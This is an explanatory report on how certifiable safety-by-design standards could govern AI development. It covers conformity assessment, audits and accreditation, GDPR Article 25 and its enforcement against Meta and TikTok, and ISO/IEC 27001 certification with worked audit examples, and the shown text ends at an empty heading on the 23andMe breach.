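# Certifiable safety-by-design standards for AI development

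## How standards, certification and audits work

A certifiable safety-by-design standard for artificial intelligence is a set of requirements for how a company builds AI systems, worded so that an outside body can check whether the company meets them. "Safety by design" means that developers build protections against harm into a system from the start rather than adding them afterwards. The idea comes from older fields. European privacy law requires organisations to build data protection into how they handle personal data, and many companies hold certificates for how they manage information security. Whether AI developers' safety work can be governed the same way depends largely on what a certificate is and who backs it.

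A standard and a certificate are different things, and different organisations produce them. *Standard vs certificate*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a standard as a document of agreed requirements, specifications or guidelines. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets such requirements. Certification is one form of it, in which an independent body gives written assurance that the requirements are met. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but does not issue certificates, despite the common phrase "ISO certification". Its *Conformity assessment* page directs anyone who wants a certificate to an external certification body.

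### From a requirement to a certificate

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be tested before they go on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. The Act does not specify the metrics or thresholds. A standards committee can define some of them, and the developer has to decide the rest.

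The developer then turns the rule into a control, a specific measure that reduces a risk. For example, it might set up a release gate that prevents engineers from shipping a model until a named manager has signed a report showing that the model's error rate stayed under a set limit. Running the control produces records. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex 4* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

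The auditor then gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed before the audit began. Suppose the developer shipped twelve model updates last year and the auditor picks four. Three have signed test reports and the fourth has an unsigned one. The missing signature is a nonconformity, meaning an unmet requirement, and probably a minor one. If two of the four had no test report, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the gate works, and the finding would be major. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (ISO/IEC 17021-1, 2015) defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the system's capability to achieve its intended results (the IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical standards). Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can add up to a major one.

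Finally, the certification body decides whether the evidence justifies a certificate, although nobody has looked at the other eight updates. The same standard states that every audit relies on sampling and cannot guarantee full conformity, and that the certified company remains responsible for conformity. Where the AI Act requires an outside assessment, a "notified body" carries it out. This is an organisation designated by a national authority. According to the law as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice, which assesses the system's technical documentation.

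The auditor in the twelve-update example never runs the model. If the requirement contains no criterion for the permitted error rate, the auditor doesn't assess whether that rate was low enough.

### Products, processes and management systems

The value of a certificate as evidence depends first on what is being certified. Certifiers of products, processes and services work to ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012). A product certifier attests that the product meets specified requirements, but schemes vary widely in how much checking they require. Some consist only of type testing, in which a laboratory tests a specimen of the design. Others add an assessment of the supplier's quality management and continued testing of samples from the production line and the open market. The difference would matter for AI because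 developers change their models often, and a one-off test covers only the version the laboratory tested.

This standard defines a process as a set of activities that turns inputs into outputs, and gives welding and heat treatment as examples. An AI equivalent might be a developer's procedure for red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its failures. The certifier would state that the procedure meets a specified method, whichever model goes through it, so a model could get bad results from a procedure that fully conforms.

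A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records that an organisation uses to direct its work towards a stated aim. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that the organisation has put the system into effect, and that the system conforms to the specified requirements and can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives. The organisation chooses those objectives, within any limits set by the standard and the law, so a company with modest safety aims could in principle hold the same certificate as one with strict aims.

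The best-known case is ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. ISO and IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, explain what this certification means in a joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. Customers can expect a certified organisation to provide products that consistently meet customer and legal requirements. But the certificate does not mean that the product itself is certified, that it is better than a competitor's, or that every item will conform. Similarly, if an AI developer had a certified management system, the certificate would be evidence about how the company works, and only indirectly about its model.

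### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) classifies checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. The provider carries out a first-party check itself, often ending with a self-declaration of conformity. A second-party check is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a hospital that examines a supplier's diagnostic software before buying it. Certification requires a third-party check, carried out by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

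If a consultant carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control, the audit is still first-party. By that definition, an external red team that tests a model under the developer's direction is doing first-party work, however skilled and honest it is. Regulators who enforce product laws for consumers count as second parties, since they represent the users' interest. A third-party audit is therefore not necessarily the strictest kind, because a regulator with legal powers may see far more than an independent certifier who depends on a contract for access.

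ISO standards are supposed to leave open who checks compliance. Under the neutrality principle, as ANSI, the American standards institute, explains it, a supplier, a purchaser and an independent body must all be able to apply the same text. So when a company says it "follows" a standard, readers can't tell from that alone who checked, or whether anyone did.

### Accreditation and the chain of trust

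Certifiers usually establish their credibility through accreditation, which is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. An accreditation body assesses certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and certifiers of products against ISO/IEC 17065. JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, describes its procedure in *Exploring Accreditation Standards*. An assessment team presents its findings to a separate panel, which decides whether to accredit the certifier and on what conditions. Monitoring continues through a five-year term.

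Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. No higher authority sits above them, although governments give legal force to parts of the system. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work across borders. It replaced two older associations, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) announced.

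Each body in this chain vouches for the competence and impartiality of the one below it, without repeating the original check. Accreditation is not compulsory everywhere. For ISO 9001, IAF and ISO describe it as an option for certifiers who want to offer more confidence, so some certificates come from unaccredited certifiers.

The ISO/IEC rules for management-system certifiers list payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. They also list familiarity, intimidation and self-review, such as when a certifier audits a system it helped set up as a consultant. The certifier must document such threats and show how it removes or reduces them. It must refuse to certify a client if their relationship makes the threat unacceptable, for example when a wholly owned subsidiary asks its parent for certification.

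### Requirements for a measure, a procedure or an outcome

Certification and audits check conformity with a requirement, so the kind of requirement matters a good deal. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

A prescriptive rule applies at the acting stage and specifies the measure to take. For example, a law could require developers to program a chatbot to answer requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). An auditor can check compliance in minutes. An outcome rule sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a car's braking system, which should pass the standard braking test whether or not it contains AI.

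A procedural rule applies at the planning stage. Under the food-safety regime HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), for example, a meat processor must identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor those limits, and correct the cause of any breach. The US rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe let the firm choose its limits and methods. Government inspectors need not approve the plan in advance, but they can read the records and take their own samples.

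A regulator has to know which measure is right before prescribing it, and has to be able to observe an outcome before requiring it. Procedural rules shift much of that burden to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules do relatively well where firms differ from one another and outputs are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both conditions, since the systems vary in design, have many uses and change quickly.

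The argument has merit, but such rules are ambiguous about what counts as good management, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. There is evidence that the rules can work. Coglianese and Crum cite research linking pollution-planning laws to lower toxic emissions, and HACCP to fewer foodborne illnesses, though they add that success is never guaranteed. Researchers in those fields could count emissions and illnesses, but it is less clear what they would count for a general-purpose AI model.

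Some requirements are too broad to fit any of these types neatly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers a possible principle for the most capable AI models, that they "should be safe and secure", which leaves developers to work out how to comply. Until someone makes the principle more specific, an auditor has little to compare the records with. The AI Act's testing rule mixes types, since it prescribes a procedure, testing against thresholds set in advance, and also indicates an outcome without putting a number on it.

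### Controls along the development pipeline

The development pipeline is the sequence of work that produces an AI system. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which Booth, Souppaya and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives security guidance for the whole pipeline. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI* lists the stages as data sourcing, design, training, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour), evaluation, and integration into other software. A slightly different division that includes the period after release is more useful for safety. The controls below are examples, and no single law or standard requires all of them.

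| Stage | Possible control | Record for an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Check that the data represent the people the system will serve | Data sources, gaps found, reasons for exclusions |
| Training | Restrict who can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Access permissions and logs |
| Testing | Red-teaming, and tests against thresholds set in advance | Signed test reports |
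| Release | A named manager's approval; filters on what goes into and comes out of the model | The decision and its conditions |
| Monitoring | A channel for users to report harm, with a duty to investigate | Incident files |
| Updating | Repeat the relevant tests after a change | Version history with test results |

Much current practice concentrates on the middle rows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a "model-centric" approach built on testing, safeguards on inputs and outputs, and limits on access to weights. Its supporters argue that action at training and release can reduce risks from later uses. Deciding not to build a system is also an important control, and it comes before any row of the table. In an example from *Regulating AI by Design*, a training text on EU law, this is the right design measure for a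 scholarship allocation system that nobody can build without unlawful discrimination.

### What could take the place of personal data?

Privacy law's duties apply when an organisation processes personal data. An auditor can check which databases hold that data, who can open them and when the data gets deleted. The harm that might follow depends on context, but nobody has to predict it to know that the duties apply. Similarly, according to Coglianese and Lazer, the US workplace safety agency's chemical-safety requirements apply to firms that hold more than a specified amount of a listed chemical.

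AI has no such substance. Its harms include bad advice, discrimination, help with cyberattacks and loss of human control over a system. The same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and for what. For example, an explanation of a software flaw can help an engineer fix it or an intruder exploit it. Coglianese and Crum point to a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists more than 1,000 AI risks. A checklist that long would be hard to audit and would still be incomplete.

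A law could instead attach duties to the model, for instance to any model above a certain size. An auditor would then know which companies to visit but not which harms to look for. Another option is to attach duties to the intended use, which suits a recruitment tool better than a general-purpose chatbot. The law could also cover only a few named severe harms, or it could follow HACCP and have auditors examine the developer's own hazard analysis.

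The last option has the widest reach and depends most on the developer's imagination. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but failed to classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing. That would have required a reviewer who could look for gaps in the plan as well as check whether the company had followed it. The central question for AI is whether a standard can be specific enough to audit and still catch hazards that the developer never wrote down.

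## Data protection by design under the GDPR

Since May 2018, Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to build privacy protections into their systems, and regulators have fined companies hundreds of millions of euros for breaching it. Its wording is general because it has to cover systems that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it. Critics have long complained that it is too general for engineers to use.

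### From cryptography to a legal duty

Data protection by design started with engineers. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum worked out ways to send anonymous messages and make untraceable payments, as Dewitte recounts in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (2023). His work led to a field that produced "privacy-enhancing technologies", which reduce or remove the personal data in a system while keeping it working. Researchers in the related field of multilateral security pointed out that a system owner's design choices could put users at risk, just as an outside attacker could.

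Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, brought the idea to policymakers in 2009 under the name "privacy by design". She set out seven principles, which in shortened form are:

1. Prevent privacy harms instead of repairing them.
2. Make privacy the default setting.
3. Embed privacy in the design.
4. Keep full functionality, without trading privacy off against other aims.
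5. Protect data over its whole life cycle.
6. Keep practices visible and open to checking.
7. Respect the user's interests.

Lee Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) reports that an international conference of data protection commissioners unanimously endorsed privacy by design in 2010. A tester can check the default-setting principle by opening a new account and looking at the settings, but a test of "embed privacy in the design" is much harder to specify.

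Some laws already included a version of this idea, such as a 1997 German law that required those who designed or selected equipment for online services to aim to use as little personal data as possible. In 2009 the EU's privacy regulators asked for a rule that would bind the designers and producers of technology as well as the organisations that use it, but Article 25 binds only the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Dewitte objects that controllers often don't design the systems they use. For example, a clinic that buys patient-record software is a controller, but the company that wrote the software may not be. The same gap would matter for AI, because one company often trains a model that many others build into their services.

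### The two duties in Article 25

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, interprets Article 25 in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Under the duty of data protection by design in Article 25(1), the controller must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the GDPR's data protection principles into effect: lawfulness, fairness, transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, storage limitation, integrity and confidentiality, and accountability. A measure can be anything from encryption to staff training. The duty begins when the controller decides how the processing will work and lasts until the processing ends. Older systems are not exempt, and in the EDPB's view, a company that can't make one comply can't use it for personal data.

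Article 25(2) requires data protection by default, which is narrower and easier to test. Unless the user chooses otherwise, a system may process only the personal data that are necessary for each specific purpose. This rule limits how much data the system collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A social network, for instance, may not show a user's data to an unlimited audience unless the user intervenes to allow it.

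When deciding which measures are appropriate, the controller must consider the state of the art, meaning the most effective technology available on the market, so a measure that was good enough at launch can later fall short. The controller may also consider cost. The EDPB reads this to mean that a controller can choose the cheaper of two effective measures but can't use cost to justify having none. The nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing also matter, as do the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's "rights and freedoms". A controller that follows a recognised standard must still assess those risks case by case.

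The guidelines break each principle down into design elements. For storage limitation, these include automatic deletion, a justified retention period, rules for back-ups and logs, and a test of whether anyone can recover deleted data. An engineer could turn most of these into development tasks, but would need much more help with the elements for fairness, which include avoiding deception, respecting people's reasonable expectations and correcting imbalances of power. The EDPB also gives small worked examples. In one, an online bookshop should have separate order forms for printed books and e-books, because it doesn't need a home address to deliver a download.

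None of these elements is binding. The controller chooses its measures and how to show that they work, either with indicators such as the number of complaints or with a written explanation of why it considers them effective. That makes Article 25 largely a procedural rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. The EDPB does insist that every measure should achieve its intended result, but it lets the controller define that result.

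### From a principle to working software

Engineers have developed methods for turning data protection principles into code. In 2014, the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman proposed eight design strategies. Four apply to the data: minimise them, hide them, separate them across systems, and aggregate them so that they describe groups rather than individuals. The other four apply to the organisation's conduct: inform people, give them control, enforce a privacy policy, and demonstrate that the policy works.

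LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, starts from seven kinds of privacy threat, whose initials form its name. Someone might link separate records, identify a person from them, prove that the person did something they want to deny, detect that a record about them exists, or disclose the data. People might also be unaware of what happens to their data, and the organisation might fail to comply with the law or its own policy. The analyst diagrams how data move through the system, checks each part against the seven threats, and picks measures for the serious ones.

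The GDPR also requires a controller to complete a formal data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. In this document, the controller describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

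An imaginary bus app shows nearby stops and gives the bus company statistics on passenger demand. The team starts by listing the data the app might collect.

| Data | Purpose | Design decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact position while the app is open | Show nearby stops | Use it on the phone and don't send it to the server |
| Start, end and time of each trip | Plan routes and timetables | Round to a district and an hour; store without an account number |
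| Position while the app is closed | None | Don't collect it |
| Email address | Recover saved stops | Optional; keep it apart from the trip records |

The threat analysis would probably highlight linking, because someone who boards at the same rural stop every morning reveals where they live, even if their name isn't recorded. In a similar example from the EDPB, a transport company finds that it could identify passengers in thinly populated areas from a single route, so it stops storing ticket numbers and cuts off the beginning and end of some journeys. The bus app could similarly omit from its statistics any district with fewer than ten trips in an hour.

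The app leaves trip recording off until the user turns it on. The server keeps individual trip records for 24 hours, then adds them to the hourly totals and deletes them. To test this, staff make trips with dummy accounts, wait a day, and search the database, logs and back-ups for the records. A colleague who knows the dummy users' home locations then tries to pick out their trips from the published statistics. If either attempt succeeds, the team doesn't release the app.

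An outside auditor could repeat all of these steps. But the GDPR does not specify the 24 hours or the ten trips, so the team chose both numbers itself, and a regulator might later find them too lenient.

### What regulators have punished

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles many of the largest cases because many technology companies have their European base in Ireland. In 2017 Facebook introduced a video uploader. When people used it together with two other features, one for viewing a profile as another user would see it and one for composing birthday greetings, the uploader created a digital key with full access to that other user's profile. In September 2018 attackers used scripts to exploit this flaw and got into about 29 million accounts, roughly 3 million of them in Europe, according to the DPC's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*.

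The DPC found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had breached both duties. Meta had not built data protection into the design of its processing, and had broken the default rule because the keys gave broader access than their task required. The DPC fined Meta €130 million for the first breach and €110 million for the second, out of a total of €251 million. In the DPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta €251 Million* (2024), deputy commissioner Graham Doyle blamed a failure to build in data protection "throughout the design and development cycle".

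The finding on defaults is more interesting for AI because it is based on how broad the access was, so it would hold even if no one at Meta could have predicted how the three features would interact. A rule against unnecessary access can guard against a hazard that the company left out of its risk analysis.

The DPC's September 2023 decision against TikTok concerned the app's default settings. For five months in 2020, TikTok made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could view their posts, on or off TikTok, as Matheson's *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data* explains. The DPC found breaches of both parts of Article 25, among other articles. Only part of the €345 million fine was for breaching the design duty, since €180 million was for giving users unclear information, according to IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision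 on TikTok and children's data*. TikTok replied that the criticised settings were three years old and went to court to have the decision set aside, as Arthur Cox's *Processing children's personal data correctly* reports.

In this case, the DPC concluded that TikTok's age checks complied with Article 25, but the Italian authority objected. The dispute went to the EDPB, which ordered the DPC to add a finding on manipulative design that the German authorities had requested. According to the DPC's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited*, the EDPB did not order the finding that Italy wanted. Two specialist regulators read the same facts and the same article differently, so a product team can hardly be sure that its design complies.

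Most cases are much smaller. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) reviewed 177 decisions on data protection by design from 26 authorities. In the largest group, authorities found that the risk assessment was missing or inadequate. A Polish waste company, for example, had printed a list of addresses where people were in quarantine with COVID-19, but its risk assessment did not consider what employees might do with the paper. In many other decisions, authorities criticised poor documentation. In another Meta case, the DPC refused to accept internal wiki pages as sufficient proof of compliance where they gave only a high-level overview. So although Article 25 is about effective protection, much of its enforcement concerns whether the company did its analysis and kept a record.

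### Certification and standards

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR let a company have its data processing certified. A scheme owner writes the criteria, and a national regulator or the EDPB approves them. If the EDPB approves them as a European Data Protection Seal, the certificate is valid across the EU. An accredited certification body then checks the company against the criteria. If a national accreditation body accredits the certifier, it must use ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products, processes and services. The certificate lasts three years at most and covers a specific processing operation, such as how a bank handles loan applications. A certificate for a management system, such as one under the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, therefore doesn't count as GDPR certification.

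Certification has a modest legal effect. According to the EDPB, regulators must take a certificate into account when they assess compliance, but the company remains responsible and must keep monitoring and improving its measures. Certification is also one factor regulators weigh when setting fines. Scheme owners describe the benefit more favorably. Brand Compliance's *European Data Protection Seal*, which describes the firm's own BC 5701:2024 scheme, presents the EDPB's approval as agreement among all European regulators that the standard leads to "demonstrably appropriate" GDPR compliance. But the EDPB approved the scheme's criteria and has not examined the companies that will use them.

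Europrivacy is the main EU-wide certification scheme. In April 2026 the EDPB approved version 82 of the scheme's criteria (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*). The update opened the scheme to companies outside Europe that are subject to the GDPR. A second set of criteria lets companies that are not subject to the GDPR use a certificate as a legal basis for receiving personal data from Europe, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. *International data transfers* (2026), from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, calls these the first approved certification instruments with which organisations outside the European Economic Area can formally show that they have the required measures. Access to European data may be a stronger reason to get certified than a regulator's goodwill.

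Uptake is harder to judge because the EDPB's official register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, lists schemes, not certificates, and a listed scheme may not have many customers. The register had 17 entries in August 2026, more than eight years after the GDPR began to apply, and one of them is an extension of Europrivacy rather than a separate scheme. So few entries for the whole of Europe still suggest that certification plays a small part in how companies comply.

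Two technical standards cover similar ground outside this system. ISO 31700-1, from 2023, sets high-level requirements for privacy by design in consumer goods and services, from first concept to disposal. EN 17529, a European standard from 2022, addresses manufacturers and service providers, including some that Article 25 does not cover. Both consist of requirements, so a private certifier could in principle assess a product against either. The result would be a GDPR certificate only if a regulator or the EDPB had approved the criteria. Following a European standard also does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the GDPR.

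### Is the duty too vague?

Ari Waldman, a US legal scholar, argues that the language of Article 25 is so vague that it leaves the provision "meaningless". Dewitte quotes him along with Bygrave, who complains that the wording hinders communication between lawmakers and the people who build systems. Before the GDPR existed, the computer scientists Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz raised a similar problem in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011). They argued that principles like Cavoukian's leave engineers unsure what to do, and that data minimisation is the place to start. Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes made a different objection in *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* (2014), arguing that nobody can simply translate legal rules into software because the rules depend on context and on weighing interests. They think the duty makes more sense as a demand that system designers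 adopt a certain attitude.

Dewitte answers that the flexibility is deliberate. Legislators wanted to get away from box-ticking, and a fixed list of measures would have gone out of date. Regulators have also filled in some of the detail. The French authority publishes a catalogue of controls, and the Norwegian one recommends measures for every stage of software development.

The fines count against the claim that the provision is meaningless. Shoosmiths' *Public by design* describes the clearest example, a €265 million fine against Meta over tools for finding people and importing contacts, imposed after an attacker exposed the data of 530 million Facebook users. The fine rested on Article 25 alone, according to *Administrative fine in the amount of 265 million euros*, a notice from Moldova's regulator, NCPDP. But other cases fit Waldman's description of the provision as a catch-all. In June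 2026, for example, the Italian authority fined the phone company Wind Tre €16.7 million over telemarketing and other infringements, and the notice that Europrivacy reposted lists Article 25 as one of eight articles.

The critics seem to be right that it is hard to predict what the duty requires. Regulators can clearly enforce the duty, despite the critics' doubts, but they usually do so years after a product's release. Facebook released its video uploader in 2017 and did not learn what Article 25 had required of it until December 2024. Certification could reduce that delay by giving companies an answer before release, if more of them used it.

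### How much of this carries over to AI

Article 25 applies to the "processing" of "personal data", but the meaning of both terms is not fully settled. Garrigues' *Newsletter Economía del Dato* (2026) reports that Spain's Supreme Court interpreted the GDPR's definition of "processing" broadly, in a case where the appeal had argued that the design duties apply before a company physically receives any data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. As published, they would leave the text of Article 25 unchanged but narrow its scope, because information would count as personal data only for a company with realistic means of identifying the person. They would also replace the national lists of processing that needs an impact assessment with a single EU list. A smaller proposal from May 2025 would have certification schemes take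 account of mid-sized companies as well as small ones.

The rule covers an open-ended set of harms. "Rights and freedoms" can include freedom from discrimination and freedom of expression as well as privacy, and nobody has tried to list every way a database might threaten them. The EDPB makes this manageable by having the controller assess what could happen to people if it violated one of the data protection principles, which are a closed list. AI law could use the same structure, without having to predict every harm, if it had its own set of principles.

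Data protection by design already works reasonably well for AI systems with a narrow task. The EDPB's guidelines give the example of an insurance company that trains a model to estimate customers' risk. The company chooses training data that represent the population, replaces names with codes, tests for discrimination during development and again before release, and keeps reviewing the results. Each step makes sense because the model has a known purpose.

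Most of the GDPR's engineering depends on that knowledge. The default rule allows only the data that are necessary for a specific purpose, and Facebook's keys were faulty because they allowed more than their task required. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it is much less clear which data are unnecessary. The case of Replika, a chatbot that users can treat as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, illustrates the problem for regulators. In April 2025 the Italian authority fined its developer, Luka, €5 million under several articles, including Article 25(1), according to the EDPB's *AI* notice on the case. Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. None of these findings concerned whether the chatbot's conversations were safe for users.

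## ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701: certified management of security and privacy

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security, and companies have been able to get certified against it since 2005. Podrecca's doctoral thesis describes it as the fourth most widespread ISO certification. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the security management system of all or part of an organisation, whereas a GDPR certificate covers one processing operation. Much like Article 25, the standard deals with threats its drafters didn't foresee by requiring the organisation to analyse its own risks. But under ISO/IEC 27001, a large industry of auditors checks whether the organisation has done so.

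### What the standard requires

The current text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), has seven clauses of requirements, numbered 4 to 10, and an annex of controls. The clauses follow ISO's common template for management-system standards, including those for quality (ISO 9001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001), so a company can run one system that meets several standards. An organisation of any size or type must meet all seven clauses to claim conformity.

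Under clause 4, a small company that runs payroll software for other firms, for example, works out who has a stake in its security and what those parties require. It also chooses the scope of its management system, but must consider how its work depends on others, such as a cloud provider. Under clause 5, top management sets a security policy, assigns responsibilities and makes sure there are enough resources.

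Clause 6 covers risk assessment. The company decides how it will score risks and how much risk it will accept. It then looks for ways its information could lose confidentiality (the wrong people see it), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (it isn't there when needed). Each risk gets an owner and an estimate of its likelihood and consequences. Suppose the company scores both from 1 to 5, multiplies them and accepts anything under 8. The theft of an engineer's password, at 3 × 5 = 15, would need treatment, while a burst pipe in the office, at 2 × 2 = 4, would not. The standard leaves the scale and cut-off to the company but requires a method that produces "consistent, valid and comparable results", which gives an auditor some ground for objecting to scores that make no sense.

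These three headings form a closed list, like the GDPR's data protection principles, so the company can sort possible losses without predicting every attack.

For each risk it won't accept, the company chooses a treatment and the controls it needs. For stolen passwords, it might require a code from the engineer's phone at login and limit who can reach the live system. It then compares its choices with the annex to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything. The annex lists 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Most are only a sentence or two long. The one on project management, for instance, requires only that the organisation integrate information security into project management. The list isn't exhaustive, and a company can design its own controls. Finally, the owner of each risk approves the treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

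The remaining clauses are about running and maintaining the system. Clauses 7 and 8 cover staff competence, documents and day-to-day operation, and require a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Under clause 9, the company audits itself, and the engineer who runs a control shouldn't audit it. Top management then reviews the results, along with trends in unmet requirements and the progress of the risk treatment plan. When something goes wrong, clause 10 requires the company to correct it, find the cause, look for the same problem elsewhere and check that the fix worked.

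### The statement of applicability

During risk treatment, the company also writes its statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including them and for excluding any others in the annex. This turns a generic standard into something an auditor can check at one particular company. A few lines from the payroll company's statement might look like this:

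| Control | Needed? | Reason | In place? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.23 Use of cloud services | Yes | A cloud provider stores the payroll data | Yes |
| 5.30 Readiness for business continuity | Yes | Clients must pay salaries on fixed dates | Not yet; due in March |
| 7.4 Physical security monitoring | No | Staff work from home and no office holds data | – |
| 8.28 Secure coding | Yes | The company writes its own software | Yes |
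| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | No contractor writes code | – |

The statement must record whether each necessary control is in place (second row). A customer may be surprised that the company can answer "not yet", in which case the auditor has to judge whether its plan for implementing the control is credible.

### From the first audit to renewal

The certification cycle is set by ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, and is the same for quality, security and AI. The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works as documented. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company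 has corrected any major nonconformity and must accept its plan for correcting any minor ones.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full renewal audit before the certificate expires. For example, the genetic testing company 23andMe first obtained an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2019. A year later, it renewed the certificate and added two privacy certificates. 23andMe (2020) named its auditor, Schellman & Company, and promised that an outside auditor would check its compliance every year.

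A software company may rewrite most of its product in three years, but its certificate stays valid because it covers how the company makes changes. This makes the approach attractive to anyone who wants to certify AI developers. However, the auditor may never examine the product that customers are using.

### One control in an engineering team

Two of the technological controls cover software development. Control 8.25 requires the organisation to set and apply rules for secure development, and control 8.28 requires it to apply secure coding principles. The payroll company requires code review under its own development policy, since neither control specifically requires it. Under that policy, a change can go live only after an engineer other than its author has approved it and an automated scan has found no serious flaw.

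The engineers enforce this rule through the code repository, which blocks a change until a second person has approved it and the scan has passed. Every change starts with a ticket explaining the reason for it, and the repository logs who wrote the change, who approved it and when. In an emergency, the engineer on call can override the block, but the policy requires someone to review the change within two working days.

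By the stage 2 audit, the team has made 640 changes in six months, 40 of them emergencies. The auditor asks for a list taken from the live servers, because a change that never had a ticket wouldn't appear in the ticket system. She picks 20 changes, including five emergencies, and asks to see the ticket, approval and scan log for each. Nineteen are in order, but nobody can find any record of a review for the other, an emergency fix made late on a Friday.

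She writes up the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them, probably as a minor nonconformity. The company has to review the Friday fix and also correct the cause of the missed review. It finds that reminders about emergency changes were going to an engineer who had left, redirects them, and searches the other emergency changes for the same problem. If 30 of the 40 had not been reviewed, the finding would probably become major.

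The auditor's finding depends on how the company worded its own policy. If the policy had required a review "where appropriate", the Friday fix might have passed. Auditors can therefore show more easily that a company broke a strict rule than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to write vague rules.

### What a valid certificate can leave out

Suppose the payroll company had set its scope as "operation of the hosting platform". Its engineering team would then have been outside the management system, and the auditor would have had no reason to ask about code changes. The company could still truthfully advertise its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A customer would have to read the scope line on the certificate to discover that it doesn't cover how the company writes its software.

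A narrow scope can be sensible when a company new to the standard starts with its most sensitive service and expands later. But the standard sets no minimum scope that would make certificates comparable. An AI developer could in principle certify its office network and customer database while leaving out the computers on which it trains its models.

Excluded controls cause a similar problem. If a contractor wrote all the payroll company's code, the company might exclude secure coding, arguing that it doesn't develop software. A careful auditor would point to the control on outsourced development and the requirement to consider dependencies on other organisations, but a less careful one might accept the argument. Customers could judge the exclusion for themselves by reading the statement of applicability, but companies often treat it as confidential, so customers have to ask for it.

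### The breach at 23andMe

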